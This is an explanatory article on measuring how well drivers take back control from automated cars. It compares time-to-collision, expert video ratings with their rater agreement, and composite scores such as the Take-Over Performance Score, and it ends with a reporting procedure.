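Driver C looks safe only because the TTC is measured to the obstacle. The overtaking car is closing on C's car at 8.3 m/s with a TTC of 1.2 s, which is lower than A's. If its driver takes half a second to react, the gap will have shrunk to 5.8 m, and the car will have to brake at 6.0 m/s² to avoid a collision.

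### Too many measures to choose from

In their 2026 review of takeover research, Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and found no criterion that researchers generally accept. But many of the indicators overlap. For a 2019 master's thesis, *Quantifying Take-over Quality*, Loosveld examined nine measures of how smoothly people drove, including the highest acceleration and jerk in each direction and the sharpness of the lane change. The data came from the Porsche simulator experiment that Doubek and colleagues later published. Principal component analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, sorted the nine into a sideways group and a lengthways group, which together accounted for 95% of the variation across 140 takeovers.

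So one sideways and one lengthways measure would have been nearly as informative as all nine. Loosveld pooled time budgets of 5, 7 and 20 seconds, and all the measures get worse when drivers have less time, so the overlap may be smaller in a study with a single scenario.

None of the nine measures would have revealed a problem with Driver C's takeover, because Driver C drove smoothly. Adding measures helps only if they cover a kind of danger the others miss.

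### Rating the takeover from video

Trained people can also watch the whole takeover and judge it. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method previously used to assess how drugs impair driving. They were dissatisfied with single measures partly because one group can react later than another but drive more smoothly, as in Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment.

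The raters work from video that shows the road, the warning display, the pedals and steering wheel and, if possible, the driver's face. Before they start, they learn how the system behaves, what the ideal solution would have been, and when the takeover counts as finished. They then work down a list, from the worst outcome to the mildest, to reach a score from 1 (perfect) to 10 (not controllable):

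1. If the driver hit something, left the paved road or lost control of the car, the score is 10.
2. If the driver endangered anyone, the score is 7 to 9. It depends on how far the car intruded into a safe distance and how violently the driver had to act to prevent a crash. A near crash scores 9.
3. If the driver made errors without endangering anyone, the score is 4 to 6. Errors include braking too hard or too late, crossing a lane marking by accident, and changing lane without indicating or looking.
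4. If there were only imprecisions, such as jerky steering, taking over with one hand or looking flustered, the score is 2 or 3.

Raters choose the exact score within each band, and a driver with many small imprecisions can end up in the error band.

Driver A would probably score between 4 and 6, because stopping in the lane when the next lane is free counts as an error. B and C would both probably score at least 7, in the dangerous range, even though C is the safest driver by minimum TTC.

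The scheme rates the driver, the car and the situation together. Raters record an error even when a late request left the driver no choice but to brake hard, or when switching off the automation required a jerk of the wheel that disturbed the car's position in the lane. This makes sense when a manufacturer wants to know whether people can cope with its system, which is the purpose Naujoks and colleagues had in mind. It is unfair to judge the driver by the same score, because a driver who did everything possible may still score 6 or 8.

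Luck also affects the score, because raters judge only what happened. A driver who changes lane without looking scores at least 4, and raters may treat the lapse more leniently if the road was empty. The same lane change in front of a fast car scores at least 7. The driver is equally careless in both cases, so a study of drivers' habits should count mirror glances separately.

### How well the raters agree

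Naujoks and colleagues measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They recommend a value above 0.6 after training.

Their first version fell short of that. Five raters scored 45 clips, and kappa on the 10-point scale averaged 0.44. One rater had missed several errors, and without that rater the average was 0.50. The team then tightened the definitions, and two of the five raters scored the same 45 clips again. Kappa for the five broad categories rose to 0.88. That figure probably overstates the scheme's reliability, because both raters had already seen the clips and the team had revised the scheme in response to those same clips.

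A second test is better evidence. Three other raters watched 66 drivers take over after 50 minutes of automated driving, with an accident blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead. Kappa for the five categories averaged 0.67. In six of the 66 clips, the scores differed by more than three points, so one rater may have recorded a driving error where another saw a near crash. The raters discussed these cases, and the researchers then averaged the three scores for each driver.

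The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the highest sideways acceleration, which accounts for about 44% of the variation in the scores, but at only 0.27 with the highest lengthways acceleration. Naujoks and colleagues take the correlations as a sign of high validity. The correlations show that raters respond to hard swerves, which are not always a sign of poor driving. The comparison did not include minimum TTC, so the experiment does not show how often ratings and minimum TTC would lead to different judgments of the same driver.

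Jarosch and Bengler applied the scheme in *Rating of Take-Over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving Using an Expert-Rating System* (2019), apparently to the same 66 drivers. Half had done a quiz meant to keep them alert, and the other half a monotonous task meant to make them sleepy. Performance was poor in both groups. Because the scheme rates the situation as well as the driver, this may be due as much to the 7-second time budget as to anything the drivers did.

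### Adding the measures into one score

Composite scores combine several measures by formula. Radlmayr, Ratter and colleagues (2019), in *Take-Overs in Level 3 Automated Driving*, proposed the best-known one, the Take-Over Performance Score. It has three components:

- vehicle guidance, or how the driver controlled the car
- mental processing, which draws on where the driver looked
- the driver's own rating of the takeover

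Experts chose the measures that go into the three components. According to Loosveld, each component is a weighted sum of its measures, and researchers can combine the three into a single score. Calculating the score requires more than a log of the car's movements. To compute it later, Loosveld had drivers wear eye-tracking glasses and asked them how complex each takeover felt and whether they had enough time.

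If Driver C never looked in the mirror, the mental-processing component could show it, and no measure based on the car's movement would. But the number of measures in each component can vary. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, presents this as an advantage, but it is a weakness because two studies can report this score but calculate it from different measures. Radlmayr also writes that the score needs more testing before it can replace the individual measures, and the experiments in the thesis report takeover time, TTC and accelerations separately.

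The choice of weights matters even when the measures being combined are fixed. Here is a much simpler danger score for the three drivers as an example, running from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). TTC counts as 1 at 0 s and 0 at 4 s. Clearance counts as 1 at 0 m and 0 at 0.75 m, and as 0 for a driver who stops. Another driver's braking counts as 1 at 10 m/s².

| Weights (TTC, clearance, other driver's braking) | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
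|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

B always ranks worst, but A and C change places. With equal weights, a controlled stop on an empty road scores almost the same as cutting off another driver. Readers who see only the total score cannot tell that the two drivers behaved so differently.

Adding measures into a composite score can also understate a crash. With equal weights, a driver who hits the obstacle without affecting anyone else would score 0.67, so the score needs a rule that gives every crash the worst value.

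Loosveld's own safety score compares each driver with the manoeuvre that Volkswagen's trajectory planner produced for the same scenario. A score of 0 means that the driver did at least as well as the planner, and 1 means a crash. The TTC part is worth working through because it treats the loss of a second differently at different levels. If the planner's minimum TTC was 3 s, the driver's score is

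- 0.125 for a minimum TTC of 2.25 s
- 0.25 for 1.5 s
- 0.625 for 0.75 s
- 1 for a collision

The score falls by a quarter of its scale as TTC drops from 3 s to 1.5 s, and by the remaining three quarters as TTC drops from 1.5 s to 0. Loosveld made the slope steeper below 1.5 s because an earlier source treated only encounters below that value as critical. The score therefore has the same problems as a fixed TTC limit, such as not accounting for speed.

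The safety score also includes the distance to the edge of the road, the distance to the overtaking car and that car's hardest braking. Loosveld gives a good reason for including both of the last two. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes can be very close without danger, while cutting in 5 m ahead of a faster car can be critical. If there is room for only one of them, the braking is the better choice.

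### What each approach needs, hides and costs

| | Needs | Hides | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single measures | positions and speeds of the car, the obstacle and other vehicles | any danger outside the chosen measures | little, once the recording exists |
| Composite score | several measures, with a scale and a weight for each; sometimes gaze data and questionnaires | which part of the takeover went wrong | extra equipment, and studies to justify the weights |
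| Expert rating | video from several angles, trained raters and an agreed ideal solution | whether the driver or the situation was at fault | training, then repeated viewing of every clip |

Naujoks and colleagues put the training at about three hours, plus two hours to score and discuss some ten practice clips. Three raters therefore need about 15 hours in total before they start. If each rater spends ten minutes on each clip, 66 takeovers add 33 hours. That is practical for a single study but hardly for thousands of takeovers recorded on the road. For those, an analyst could use single measures to pick out the cases that raters should watch.

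For most research, the best default is to report each measure separately. Readers can then recompute the measures, disagree about their importance and combine them later. Expert ratings are also useful when a study compares very different situations, such as a blocked lane and a sharp bend, because TTC may be undefined in one of them.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers agree that one measure is not enough, but they have not agreed on what to use instead. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists the expert rating, the Take-Over Performance Score and a Takeover Performance Index as ways around the limits of single measures.

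Liang, Kästle and colleagues kept their measures separate in the Delft experiment. After each takeover, they also asked drivers how many seconds they would have liked to add to or take off the time budget, whether they had worried about an accident, and whether they were satisfied with their performance. The first question is especially useful because the answer is in seconds, so a designer can compare it directly with the time budget.

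By contrast, Liang and colleagues call in their 2026 review for a composite of objective measures, such as reaction time and minimum TTC, and subjective ones, such as workload and comfort. They suggest that researchers could set the weights according to the goals of the design or by asking participants to choose between pairs of measures. They propose this for future research and do not supply any weights.

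One argument for combining minimum TTC and braking in a single score is that drivers often achieve a long minimum TTC by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may make people trust the automation less. This is a good reason to report braking beside TTC but a weaker reason to merge them, because in a single score gentle braking could offset a short minimum TTC.

### A reporting procedure

The following steps suit a study of takeovers before an obstacle. Most of the measures come from the same recording.

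1. Fix the purpose before looking at the data. To compare two warning sounds in one scenario, single measures are enough. To decide whether people can cope with a system, add an expert rating. To judge one driver, report the TTC at the first action as well.

2. Define the TTC variant by its object, colliding path and time window. For swerves, use lane-position TTC.

3. Add a measure of braking effort. The required deceleration when braking begins shows whether a low TTC came from a late reaction or from the end of a controlled stop. Give it only for drivers who braked, and state how many did not. On anything but a dry road, also give the grip.

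4. Add a measure of passing distance. Report obstacle clearance for drivers who passed the obstacle, along with the width assumed for it, and the stopping distance for those who halted.

5. Add a measure of the effect on other traffic. The hardest braking by any other vehicle is the most direct. In a simulator, also describe how the other cars respond to a lane change.

6. Show every driver's value, not only the average. Ten drivers with a minimum TTC of 2.0 s have the same average as nine with 2.2 s and one with 0.2 s, but only the second group contains a near miss. Count crashes separately and define them. Loosveld counted 13 crashes in the Porsche experiment, including cases in which the car reached the edge of the road. For the same 25 drivers, Doubek and colleagues reported only eight collisions and departures from the road.

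7. State what the study did not measure. If nobody recorded where drivers looked, the results cannot show whether they checked the next lane. If that lane was always empty, the study cannot show how the same drivers would have managed in traffic.
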